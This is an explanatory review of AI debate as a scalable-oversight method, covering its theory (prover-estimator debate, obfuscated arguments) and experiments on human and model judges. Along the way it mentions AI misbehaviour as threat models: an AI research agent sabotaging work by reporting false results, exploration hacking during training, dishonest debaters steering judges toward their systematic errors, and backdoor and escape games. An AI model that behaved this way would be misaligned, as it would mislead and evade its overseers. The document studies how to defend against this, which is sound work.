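Splitting a claim into smaller ones allows a different kind of cheating, known as the obfuscated arguments problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a large number *x* that is the product of two secret primes. Alice says that *x* is prime. A standard test quickly shows Bob that she is wrong, but doesn't reveal the factors. Alice divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Bob knows that one of these claims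 is false, but to find out which, he would have to factor *x*, and the RSA cryptosystem relies on that being hard.

Bob can only guess which claim is false. If exactly one claim in ten is false at each level, he has a one-in-ten chance of picking it at the first level and a one-in-a-thousand chance of picking correctly at all three. If he picks wrongly at any level, he ends up challenging a true claim and loses. Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either, but she doesn't need to know to win. This problem also emerged without prompting in earlier debate experiments.

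### Betting on the subclaims

In prover-estimator debate, Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into subclaims, but Bob, the estimator, states how likely each one is to be true instead of having to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. She gains in proportion to his error if she is right about the direction, and loses if she is wrong. The debate continues within that subclaim, and human judgement settles the last one.

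In the factoring example, Bob can say that exactly one of the ten claims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. This fits his view that *x* is not prime, and it gives every claim a 90% chance of being true. Suppose Alice picks a range and says that 90% is too low. In a one-round version of the game, she gains 0.1 if the range has no factor, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 0.9 if it has one. Her average gain is zero because she doesn't know which of Bob's estimates are too low, so obfuscation no longer helps her.

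The same rule can hurt an honest Alice. Suppose her argument needs ten subclaims, all of them true, and Bob gives each a 95% chance. If he assumes that no two would fail together, the chance that at least one fails is 50%, so he can give her true conclusion only a 50% chance. Alice can then point only to an error of five percentage points in each subclaim, although together these errors produced an error of 50 points in the conclusion.

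The protocol deals with this by raising the stakes at each level, and its guarantee for honest provers requires the argument to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. An argument that needs all ten of its subclaims has a ρ of 10. Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast this with an argument that relies on the majority result of scientific studies. If two-thirds of the studies find that a drug works, a quarter of those positive findings would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are. The stakes grow by a factor of ρ per level so that small errors lower down can offset the large one at the top.

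The main theorem has two halves. Suppose an honest Alice can answer every subclaim and her argument is ρ-stable at each of *d* levels. Then on nearly all questions, her expected payoff is at least

$$\frac{1}{\rho^{\,d+1}}$$

whatever Bob does. And against any strategy of Alice's, honest or not, some Bob with not much more computing power can hold her average payoff to at most

$$\frac{\Pr[\text{Alice is right}]}{\rho^{\,d+1}} + \eta$$

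where η is an error that Bob can shrink by computing more. An Alice who is right 60% of the time therefore earns at most about 60% of the honest payoff, and training for payoff should push her towards the truth. The second half holds even for unstable and obfuscated arguments. If Alice has a true argument but no stable way of presenting it, she loses, so the protocol fails by rejecting truths.

"Not much more" computing power describes how the requirement grows, and the actual amount can still be large. With ρ = 4 and three levels, the honest payoff is 1/256, so η has to be well below that, and the bound on Bob's work grows with 1/η². The bound also contains a factor of 2<sup>3q</sup>, where *q* is the number of subclaims per level. For ten subclaims, that factor alone is about a billion, which is why Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat *q* as a small constant. An earlier preprint defined stability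 in a way that broke the main theorem, so the definition given here is the corrected one from the July 2026 revision.

### How much the judge has to read

Human attention is scarce, and *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of it a debate needs. Its measure, debate query complexity, is the smallest number of bits, from the question and the transcript combined, that a judge must read to be certain of deciding a yes-or-no question correctly. The debaters can make the transcript as long as they like.

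Suppose a circuit of about a million logic gates computes the answer. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob either accepts her work or names one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge then reads 23 bits: 20 to identify the gate and 3 for Alice's values for its two inputs and output. The judge checks only that gate. In general, the judge reads at most log₂ *s* + 3 bits for a circuit of size *s*.

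The main theorem applies the same trick to the judge. Alice writes out the computation the judge would have done on an ordinary debate, and Bob points to a mistake in it. The result is

$$\mathsf{PSPACE/poly} = \{f : \mathrm{DQC}(f) \leq O(\log n)\}$$

where DQC is debate query complexity and *n* is the length of the question. PSPACE/poly is PSPACE with some extra stored information that depends only on the question's length. In plain words, every problem that efficient debate can decide at all, it can decide with a judge who reads a number of bits that grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. Hardly anything could be cheaper. A judge who reads *k* bits can choose among at most 2<sup>k</sup> positions, so a question whose answer depends on all *n* of its bits needs at least log₂ *n*.

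The theorem again assumes all-powerful debaters. Bits are also an odd measure of human effort, since one sentence of a contract can take a lawyer an hour. When the judge reads less, the verdict depends more on each reading. If the judge misjudges the one gate that Bob names, the verdict will be wrong, because the judge doesn't check any of the other million gates.

### When the judge is wrong about the last step

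In the prime example, suppose the judge believes that 15 is prime. Alice can then win by claiming a count of seven. Even though Bob challenges correctly every time and the debate narrows to whether 15 is prime, the judge gives the wrong verdict.

Random mistakes are fairly harmless. If a judge is right 70% of the time and errs independently on each attempt, the majority of 11 attempts is right about 92% of the time. Repetition doesn't correct systematic mistakes, and a debater can steer towards them. If a debate could end on any of a million small questions and the judge is systematically wrong about only 1% of them, a dishonest debater has 10,000 such questions to aim for and may need only one.

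Irving and colleagues worried from the start that people tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe. *Confirmation Bias*, by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, warns that evaluators' biases can cause systematic errors in scalable oversight. The last step of a debate may also use concepts that the judge doesn't know. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long that comes down to whether one statement about "free functors" follows from three others, which someone who has never heard of a functor could check by logic alone. They expect this to make readers uneasy, and they leave open whether real people can do it reliably. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), human judges tended to be more accurate when they relied on physical evidence. This hints that debates may be safer when they end on such evidence, but the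 samples were small.

Irving and colleagues suggest training an AI judge to predict human verdicts, because people can't judge every debate. A judge that predicted those verdicts perfectly would reproduce every systematic human mistake.

Judge errors may do even more harm when debaters have to learn what the judge accepts. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that the earlier theorems prove a winning strategy exists, but not that training will find it. They construct problems on which a learner makes *d* mistakes in total with a perfect judge, but if the judge gets *k* debates wrong, every learner's mistakes grow at least in proportion to *d* × *k*. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees labels directly, the error rate eventually settles near the rate of bad labels, but in debate it may never do so. These are constructed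 worst cases, and nobody has shown that real training behaves like them.

### Containing systematic errors

One response is to accept only arguments that hold even if some of the judge's answers are wrong. In the 2025 post *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, and that nobody knows which ones. Bob, who is trying to refute Alice, may choose any set of questions up to that fraction and change the judge's answers to them however he likes. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that holds against every such change. This resembles stability, except that Bob can place the errors where they most damage Alice's argument.

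The difficulty is choosing the set of questions that ε is a fraction of. People might be wrong about 1% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters could steer every debate to that 1%. Measuring errors on the questions that debates produce would avoid this. Those questions are easy to collect from trained debaters, but they may be so odd that nobody knows how often people get them wrong.

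A commenter on the post asked how anyone could measure ε when many of the questions have no known answer. The reply suggested having larger teams of experts spend more time on some questions and comparing the results. It also suggested raising ε until the system stops being useful and then backing off a little, but this bases the margin on usefulness and gives little evidence that it is safe. Another objection was that only a tiny fraction of all questions are relevant to any one debate, so Bob might be able to overwrite all of the relevant ones, and then Alice could never win.

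Another response is to use several judges. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) show that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win and argue that diverse juries may reduce the risk. If three judges are each wrong on 1% of questions and their errors are independent, a majority is wrong on about 0.03%. Out of a million possible endings, a dishonest debater could then exploit about 300, down from 10,000 with one judge. If the judges all make the same errors, the jury adds nothing. Carro and colleagues saw this in panels of copies of one model, where majority voting preserved a shared false belief and seven judges did no better than three.

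### What a safety case asks of the judge

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), Buhl, Pfau, Hilton and Irving outline one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The company trains the agent through debate. The argument needs four claims to hold:

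- The agent has become good at the debate game.
- Being good at the game means that the agent is mostly honest.
- The agent won't become much less honest once it is in use.
- The setting can tolerate some errors.

The judge matters most for the second claim. If the judge's errors let dishonest arguments win, an agent that is excellent at debate may be excellent at exploiting those errors. Under the fourth claim, the judge can make occasional mistakes as long as no single one leads to disaster, but it can't make mistakes that a debater could learn to produce at will. Irving's post identifies systematic human error as a weak point of this safety case.

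The first claim can fail even with an excellent judge. An agent might avoid trying certain arguments during training so that they are never rewarded, a behaviour known as exploration hacking. *Can we trust the judge?* describes a suggestion by Buhl and colleagues to hold Alice fixed while training Bob to find flaws in her answers that a human judge might miss. This would help the judge only if the judge could recognise the flaws Bob found.

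These results are hard to apply to research, because much of it doesn't come down to a step that anyone can simply check. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that alignment research is full of "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. A post of the same name adds that debate may fail on such tasks because it has no good way to combine correlated evidence. For example, ten experiments that share a faulty dataset are much weaker evidence than ten independent ones, but a judge who looks at any one of them may find nothing wrong. Prover-estimator debate can represent such correlations in principle, since Bob may state how the subclaims' probabilities depend on one another. But if Bob has to describe every combination of answers, his work grows exponentially with the number of subclaims.

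## What arguments and critiques add to a judge's accuracy

The theorems describe perfect debaters, but experimenters have to use ordinary language models prompted to argue, and judges that can make mistakes at any point in the debate. The debaters in the experiments below were not trained against their judge, so the results show how much an argument helps before any model has learned that judge's weaknesses.

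### When the judge can't see the evidence

Many of the early experiments used reading comprehension. The debaters could read a long story, while the judge saw only a question about it, two possible answers and what the debaters said. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found that debate helped in this setting. Debaters could quote short passages, and a tool confirmed that the quotes were real. With stronger judges, accuracy after a debate reached 75.6%, compared with 92.5% for a judge that could read the story.

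Khan and colleagues also made the debaters more persuasive, for example by generating several arguments and keeping the most convincing one, and this made judges more accurate. In consultancy, where a single model argues for an assigned answer, more persuasion made judges less accurate. Khan and colleagues suggest that their models already argued well for correct answers because of earlier training, so the extra optimisation mostly improved the case for wrong ones. In a debate, the opponent's arguments improve too.

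This was encouraging, but hiding information from a judge is a poor substitute for a capability gap. The judge could have answered most of the questions by reading the story, so the debaters were supplying facts that it already knew how to use. In the patch dispute, this would be like hiding the project's documentation from the arbiter, where a single verified quote about empty lists would settle the dispute. An arbiter facing a real capability gap has the documentation and all of the code but still can't work out what the code does. A quote wouldn't solve that problem, and no tool can verify an argument the way it can verify a quote.

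### When the judge can see everything

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on nine sets of questions. Some sets relied on an article that the judge couldn't see, while the others covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, with nothing hidden. Gemini Pro 1.5 argued both sides over three rounds, and four models of different strengths served as judges.

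When the article was hidden, every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, was more accurate with debate than when answering alone. All the judges, including Gemma, were more accurate when given the article than with any debate.

When no information was hidden from the judge, the effect of debate depended on which model was judging. On the text questions, Gemma did worse with debate than alone, as did Gemini Pro 1.5, which judged debates between copies of itself. GPT-3.5 did better with debate (p = 0.037, where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if debate had no real effect), and Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no clear difference (p = 0.1). Kenton and colleagues consider GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 the most informative judges for studying oversight, because Gemma was probably too weak to follow the arguments and Gemini Pro 1.5 was no weaker than the debaters. The benefit of debate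 for GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 was small or absent.

One possible reason is that developers tune models to answer questions, while judging a debate is an unfamiliar task. Asking the judges to reason step by step before ruling either had no effect on their accuracy or reduced it, perhaps because weak judges then relied on their own reasoning instead of the better reasoning in the debate.

### Choosing a fair baseline

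Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task, but the comparison overstates its advantage. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that experiments showing this advantage assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so a judge that believes every consultant scores 50%. In open consultancy, the consultant picks the answer it thinks is right. On the text questions with nothing hidden from the judge, Gemini Pro 1.5 picked correctly 84% of the time, so the same judge would score 84%.

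Debate was no more accurate overall than open consultancy, and it was less accurate when the articles were hidden. But the two methods produced different errors. An open consultant convinced the judge about equally often whether it was right or wrong. When a second model had to argue against the first one's choice, the judge rejected far more of the wrong answers, but also somewhat more of the right ones. This can be an improvement if the verdicts are used as rewards, even when overall accuracy stays the same.

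### Five pairs of models

Elasky and colleagues removed both the hidden information and the forced lying at once. In their version of debate, a proposer writes a solution and defends it, and the same model, acting as a critic, says whether it agrees. A weaker model acts as the judge. It sees the problem, the solution and both sets of speeches, then labels the solution correct or incorrect. The baseline, open consultancy, uses the same solution without a critic.

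The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new grid. The table gives each model's success rate when solving the tasks alone, and the change in the judge's macro-F1 when debate replaced consultancy. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Debater and judge | Task | Debater alone | Judge alone | Gain in points | p |
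|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) | < 0.001 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) | < 0.001 |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) | 0.003 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) | 0.23 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) | 0.93 |

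Debate clearly helped three pairs. For the other two, the experiment was large enough to rule out gains of more than about 3 to 5 points, but not smaller ones.

A critique can help a judge reject wrong solutions or accept correct ones. When the larger Qwen model added its opening critique to a solution, the judge's acceptance rate fell by 35 percentage points for wrong solutions and rose by 1.8 points for correct ones. The critic typically supplied something the judge could check, such as an input on which the program fails. On its own, Opus 4.5 rejected too many correct solutions to puzzles it couldn't solve. The critique raised its acceptance rate by 33 points for correct solutions, but also by 8.5 points for wrong ones.

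### What the critic and judge each need

The gap in problem-solving ability between a model and its judge doesn't explain which pairs benefited. The larger Qwen model solved 8.5 percentage points more problems than its judge, and gpt-oss-120B solved 8.7 points more than its judge, but of these two judges only the Qwen one improved. The smaller Qwen pair had a wider gap of 13.2 points, and its judge didn't improve.

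Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions instead. The first is that the critic must be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. This held for the three pairs that gained. In the other two, the critic and the judge were about equally good at it, so the critic had little to add. All five critics were better at checking solutions than at writing them, so that alone isn't enough.

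The second condition is that the judge must check what the critic says. In a review of sampled transcripts, the three judges that benefited did their own derivation before reaching a correct verdict in at least 91% of the debates. For gpt-oss-20B, the rate was 82% in consultancy but 31% in debate, where it mostly summarised the disagreement once a critic had spoken.

Neither condition held in the two unsuccessful pairs, so the experiment can't show what happens when only one fails. Five pairs are also too few to establish a general rule. The conditions are still worth testing before relying on a critic, by comparing the critic's accuracy with the judge's on tasks with known answers and reading some transcripts to see whether the judge does any checking.

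In the successful cases, each judge's macro-F1 after hearing the critic was within 3 points of the critic's own, so accepting the critic's verdict would have worked about as well. The reason to keep the judge is that a critic might be dishonest. These critics gave their own opinions and nobody asked them to deceive, so the experiment doesn't show how much the judge would protect against a dishonest critic.

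### One critique gives most of the benefit

In the three pairs that gained, the judges needed only the critic's first message. Cutting all later speeches left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged and made no measurable difference to macro-F1. Kenton and colleagues likewise found no significant effect when they cut debates from three rounds to one.

This differs greatly from the theory, in which many rounds narrow a large claim to one small step. The tasks may explain part of the difference. For example, once a critic has named an input that breaks a program, there is nothing left to narrow. Models not trained in debate may also be poor at using the extra rounds, so those rounds could still prove valuable in training.

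The benefit came from the criticism, not just the extra text. On code, Elasky and colleagues added a second consultant that wrote and defended its own solution. This changed macro-F1 by a statistically insignificant 2.1 points for the larger Qwen pair (p = 0.24) and lowered it by 5.6 points for the smaller pair (p = 0.003).

How much a critic adds also depends on how well the judge does without one. Two reruns with the larger Qwen debaters show this:

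| Judge and instructions | Consultancy macro-F1 | Debate macro-F1 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B, original | 0.692 | 0.833 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, simpler | 0.774 | 0.847 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, original | 0.805 | 0.837 | 3.3 |

In a rerun with different instructions for the judge, debate scores barely changed, while consultancy scores rose. About half of the 14-point gain therefore depended on the original instructions, which had lowered the consultancy baseline. Those instructions told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and work through an example itself. In some debates, the smaller judge invented a counterexample, made arithmetic mistakes in it and overruled both debaters. The puzzle pairs were not rerun with different instructions, so their gains may be inflated in the same way.

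### People and models judging the same debates

Carro and colleagues tested human judges as well as models, on questions about scientific and technological developments such as supersonic aircraft and 3D-printed organs. Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement and a false one in three short rounds. Judges chose between the statements before and after the debate.

The study collected 507 human judgments over five experiments, but its main result comes from 92 people who each read one debate. The number who were right rose from 38 (41.3%) before the debate to 53 (57.6%) afterwards (p = 0.028, after correction for multiple tests). Nineteen people switched to the right answer and four switched away from it.

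A separate group of 80 people questioned a single consultant, which argued for the false statement half the time. Their accuracy did not improve (51.3% before, 48.8% after, p = 1.0), but their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, a larger increase than among people who saw a debate.

The human result is promising but modest, since 53 right answers out of 92 is not clearly better than the 50% expected from random guessing. The debate group also started lower than the consultancy group, which left it more room to improve. Another group of 89 people answered a final question about a different aspect of the topic they had read about. They scored 58.4%, also not significantly above chance, so it remains unclear whether what people learn from one debate carries over to related questions.

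Gains were larger when judges voted. The researchers sorted 216 people who had read debates into 72 groups of three, after the fact, and counted each group's majority answer. Group accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it, or from 45.8% to 65.3% with votes weighted by confidence (p = 0.028 for both). The same people improved by about 13 points individually, so voting accounts for roughly six points of the gain. Discussion among judges produced no measurable additional gain.

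The model judges saw debates on the same topics, with varied results:

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 0.068 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | < 0.01 |

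People gained the most, but five of the six models in the table were still far more accurate than people after the debate. The models probably knew many of the facts from training, so they had little to learn from a debate, and the side arguing for the false answer could talk them out of answers they already had right.

Carro and colleagues instructed judge models to start from either a true or a false general belief about each topic, so that they would have more to learn. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1% (p < 0.001) and GPT-4o's from 53.8% to 60.9% (p = 0.022). Claude Sonnet 4's overall accuracy hardly changed. It rose slightly when the model started from a true belief and fell slightly when it started from a false one, so debate tended to reinforce the starting belief. These effects are hard to interpret because the prompt told models both to answer from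 an assigned viewpoint and to abandon it if the debate gave good reasons. A model that sticks to its belief may just be following the first instruction.

### Judges who already know the model's answer

A human overseer often knows which answer the model prefers and that the model is usually right. Recchia and colleagues studied people in this position, using questions on law, medicine and Lojban, a constructed language. Participants knew the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Its actual accuracy was 75%.

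In the first study, 192 people answered four questions each, then questioned the model and answered again. Their final accuracy was 71%, significantly below the model's own (p = 0.007), so they would have done better to accept its answers without discussion. Half of them had read the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation. This made no significant difference overall, but when the model was wrong, people who had read both arguments were more accurate (p < 0.001). That comparison wasn't planned in advance, but it matches Kenton and colleagues' finding that opposing arguments help model judges most when the overseen model is wrong.

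The second study gave people much more time, about 20 minutes of online research per question. It paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each. All of them saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and half also received GPT-4's list of points to investigate. The list didn't improve accuracy, which was 73% with it and 74% without it (p = 0.19). Experts later judged that only about 40% of the points were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

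Doing research made both groups more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. Someone who confirms one claim in an argument may start to trust its conclusion, even if the mistake lies elsewhere in the argument. Ten other people did the research without seeing any AI answer and also averaged 73%. Two of them scored higher than all 106 people in the main study. A group this small provides only weak evidence, but the result is a reason to have overseers investigate before they see the model's answer.

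The study also offers an explanation for a 2022 finding by Bowman and colleagues that people working with a chatbot outperformed both the chatbot and people alone. In a reanalysis of the factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the chatbot were less likely to be right. Participants may have been answering the questions they knew and accepting the chatbot's answers to the rest. This strategy doesn't require anyone to evaluate an argument. It works well while people know things that the model doesn't, so its advantage shrinks as models learn more.

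### How the capability gap changes the odds

All of these studies compare a few judges and debaters. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to describe how the chance of successful oversight changes across many models. They treated oversight as a game and used Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players by their results. If the overseer's rating in a game is *E<sub>G</sub>* and its opponent's is *E<sub>H</sub>*, the overseer wins with probability

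$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

Equal ratings give 50%, and an overseer rated 400 points lower wins about 9% of the time.

The study relates these ratings, which are specific to one game, to general ability as measured by a public ranking of chatbots. The line relating the two is flat for models too weak to play, then rises, and becomes flat again once extra ability no longer helps. The slope of the rising part shows how much each side's rating rises with general ability.

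In debate, more capable models made better judges on three of the four question sets. More capable debaters were no harder to judge, possibly because greater skill helps the honest side as much as the dishonest one. In a game about hidden backdoors in code, however, general ability helped the attacker more than the reviewer. Stronger attackers gained mostly by writing more backdoors that worked, and their working backdoors were no harder to spot than those of weaker attackers.

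Engels and colleagues then estimated what would happen if a trusted model oversaw a slightly stronger one, which then oversaw a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so if each of five steps had a 90% chance, all five would succeed only 59% of the time. With the best number of steps, they put the chance of overseeing a model 400 points more capable at 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for the party game Mafia, 10.0% for backdoors and 9.4% for a simulated AI escape.

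Debate's figure looks much better than it is because a judge who picks a side at random gets half of all debates right, whereas a random player almost never wins the other games. At this gap, the estimate puts debate less than two points above guessing. The estimate is also an extrapolation, because the experiments tested only single steps.

Better models were found to make better judges, but Recchia and colleagues point out that the questions didn't get harder as the models improved, so the stronger judges may simply have known more of the answers. Separating this knowledge from skill at judging debates would require comparing each judge's accuracy with and without the debate, on questions that become harder as the debaters become stronger.

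### What reconciles the results

Much of the conflict between results comes from comparing debate with different baselines. Debate usually beats a consultant that argues for the wrong answer half the time, although it didn't with Claude Sonnet 4 as judge in the study by Carro and colleagues. It much less consistently beats a judge working alone, or simply trusting a model that is usually right. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which an oversight protocol with human judges beat open consultancy with a modern frontier model. The later human experiment isn't such a test, because its consultant had to argue for an assigned answer.

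In each successful case, the arguments gave the judge something it lacked and could use. In the reading experiments, this was a verified quote. For the Qwen judge, it was often an input that broke the program, and for the people reading about supersonic aircraft, it was probably unfamiliar facts. This would explain why arguments tend to add little for very weak judges, which can't use them, and for judges as strong as the debaters, which don't need them.

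But that account doesn't predict results for individual models. In Carro and colleagues' study, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 were almost equally accurate before the debates, but afterwards one had improved by 5.6 points and the other had dropped by 6.3. It also doesn't explain why gpt-oss-20B largely stopped checking solutions once it had a critique, while the larger Qwen judge kept checking them. Anyone choosing a judge would have to test that model with the critic it will work with.

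It is also unclear how well any of these judges would handle a model that is good at deception. Kenton and colleagues warn that their debaters' training encouraged honesty, which may have weakened the dishonest side. If so, debate may help judges less than measured when the models can argue equally well for either answer.

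## Checks a judge can run before ruling

The models arguing in a debate may be mistaken or dishonest. A judge relies on them less if it can check some facts itself, for example by running the disputed code. The table lists eight kinds of check, starting with the one that depends least on the judge's opinion.

| Check | What goes in | What comes out | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof checking | A statement and its proof, both in a formal language | Accepted or rejected | Whether the statement means what people intended |
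| Running code or tests | A program and some inputs | An output, an error, or a pass or fail | What happens on inputs nobody tried |
| Recomputing a result | The figures and the method | A number to compare with the claimed one | Whether it was the right calculation |
| Inspecting files or software | The final state of a file or application | The values stored there | Anything not stored as data, such as whether a layout is clear |
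| Looking up sources | A factual claim | Passages that bear on it | Whether the source is right |
| Comparing with a reference answer | The answer and a known solution | Match or mismatch | Whether the reference is right or the method sound |
| Checking reasoning step by step | A written argument | A verdict on each step | Whether the argument misread the question |
| Scoring against a rubric | The answer and a list of criteria | A score for each criterion | Whether the criteria cover what matters |

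The order is only rough, because much depends on how the judge sets up the check. A Python interpreter is unbiased, but it runs any test the judge gives it, even a badly chosen one.

### Running the disputed patch

In the patch dispute, the arbiter can call the function with an empty list. If the program stops with a division error, Model B is right about the crash, whatever Model A argues. The arbiter still has to find out whether the project allows empty lists, which this test can't show.

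If the function returns normally, B's objection fails, but that doesn't settle A's claim about every other allowed input. Further tests on a single number, a very long list or a list with a missing value can support that claim without proving it. The arbiter also has to check that it is running the patched version, since the old one may crash on inputs that the patched one handles.

### Choosing the next check

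You and colleagues use the name "Agent-as-a-Judge" for a judge that gathers evidence in this way before it rules. Their survey describes the process as a loop:

$$c_t \sim \pi(r_t), \qquad o_t = \Omega(c_t), \qquad r_{t+1} = u(r_t, c_t, o_t), \qquad \text{verdict} = g(r_T)$$

The record, *r<sub>t</sub>*, is everything the judge has to go on after *t* checks, and π is its policy for choosing the next check, *c<sub>t</sub>*. Running the check (Ω) returns an observation, *o<sub>t</sub>*, which the judge adds to its record using the update rule *u*. When it stops, at step *T*, it uses a final rule, *g*, to turn the record into a verdict. For the patch, the loop might go like this:

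1. The judge starts with the patch and the two claims. It calls the function with an empty list and gets a division error.
2. It records that the crash is real, which leaves the question of whether empty lists are allowed. It searches the documentation and finds a line that rules them out.
3. It looks at how the project uses the function in practice, and finds that one of the project's own tests passes in an empty list.
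4. It finds nothing that explains the discrepancy, stops, and rules that the evidence conflicts.

A judge that stopped after the second step would have ruled for Model A, so deciding when to stop can matter as much as any check. Some judges run a fixed sequence of checks, others revise their plan as results come in, and some search for sources only when their confidence is low. Judges may stop when several of them agree, when the verdict no longer changes, or when the evidence seems sufficient. As You and colleagues warn, none of these signals is a calibrated measure of confidence on its own.

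More checks also create more places to go wrong. The judge may test the wrong claim, retrieve weak evidence or misread a result, and its verdict will then look better supported than it is. This may be one reason why the gains from agentic judging are uneven. You and colleagues compared five agentic judges with three that only reason in text, using three standard sets of paired answers:

| Test | TIR-Judge | Four other agentic judges | Three text-only judges |
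|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 89.1% | 52.0–87.6% | 80.1–86.0% |
| RM-Bench | 83.7% | 50.2–66.9% | 70.4–73.9% |
| JudgeBench | 66.7% | 44.8–51.9% | 64.6–67.7% |

On JudgeBench, where one answer in each pair is objectively correct, four of the five agentic judges did about as well as guessing. The comparison with text-only judges is not entirely fair, because two of those four ran on Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose model, while the text-only judges had been trained for the task. The tests also present two finished texts, so a judge gains little by finding evidence outside them. Still, the results show that adding tools and extra steps to a judge doesn't guarantee better verdicts.

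### Training a judge to use code

TIR-Judge, the exception in that comparison, learned to use its tool in training. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, started from small Qwen3 models and let them write and run Python while judging, up to three times per case. The reward for each case was

$$R = R_c \times (0.1 + 0.9 \cdot \mathbf{1}[R_t = 1 \wedge R_f = 1])$$

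*R<sub>c</sub>* is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. *R<sub>t</sub>* is 1 if the code ran without errors and within the limit of three runs, and *R<sub>f</sub>* is 1 if the output followed the required format. A right verdict therefore earned the full reward with clean code but only a tenth with broken code. For questions about safety or general helpfulness, the full reward also required the judge not to use the tool, so it learned when code was unlikely to help.

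Giving a model the tool without this training barely changed its accuracy when comparing pairs of answers. On pairs from five sets of reasoning, coding and instruction-following tasks, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model picked the right answer 65.5% of the time without code and 65.7% with it. After training, it reached 75.7%. When the untrained model scored answers one at a time, using the tool lowered its accuracy from 61.1% to 56.7%.

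One example shows the effect of training. The judges compared two responses to a prompt asking for a letter to a friend, written entirely in capitals and using the letter O at least 40 times. TIR-Judge wrote a few lines of code and found that the first response had 58 O's and was all in capitals, while the second had 60 but included some lower-case text. It correctly chose the first. The untrained model counted 23 and 20 by reading, mistakenly treated 20 as the larger number, and chose the second.

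Some of the improvement could have come from practice at judging rather than from using code. To test this, Xu and colleagues trained another version on the same data with code switched off. The version with code was more accurate on reasoning and instruction following, and the text-only version was slightly better on chat and safety. The trained judge also made fewer syntax errors than the untrained one (1.2%, against 4.95%), though these figures don't count programs that ran without errors but tested the wrong thing.

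### Where tools help and where they hurt

Most people who build a judge will add tools to an existing model without retraining it. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Findeis, Weers and colleagues, 2025) tested this with web search for factual claims and code execution for programs and mathematics. A model first selected the tools that suited the answers, and if none did, the system used an ordinary judge.

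The tools helped most with hard programming problems. ArenaHard, a strong existing judge built on GPT-4o, picked the correct program in 38% of pairs without tools and 72% with them. Every judge without tools did worse than chance on these problems. GPT-4 wrote the wrong programs and the right ones came from an existing dataset, so the judges may have preferred a style close to their own until they could run the code.

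On long factual answers, web search helped less when the judge was already good. A GPT-4o judge with a minimal prompt went from 63% to 81% when it could search the web. With ArenaHard's longer prompt, which also asks the model to write its own answer first, the same model scored 78% without search, and search added only two points. It therefore makes sense to try a better prompt before building a search tool.

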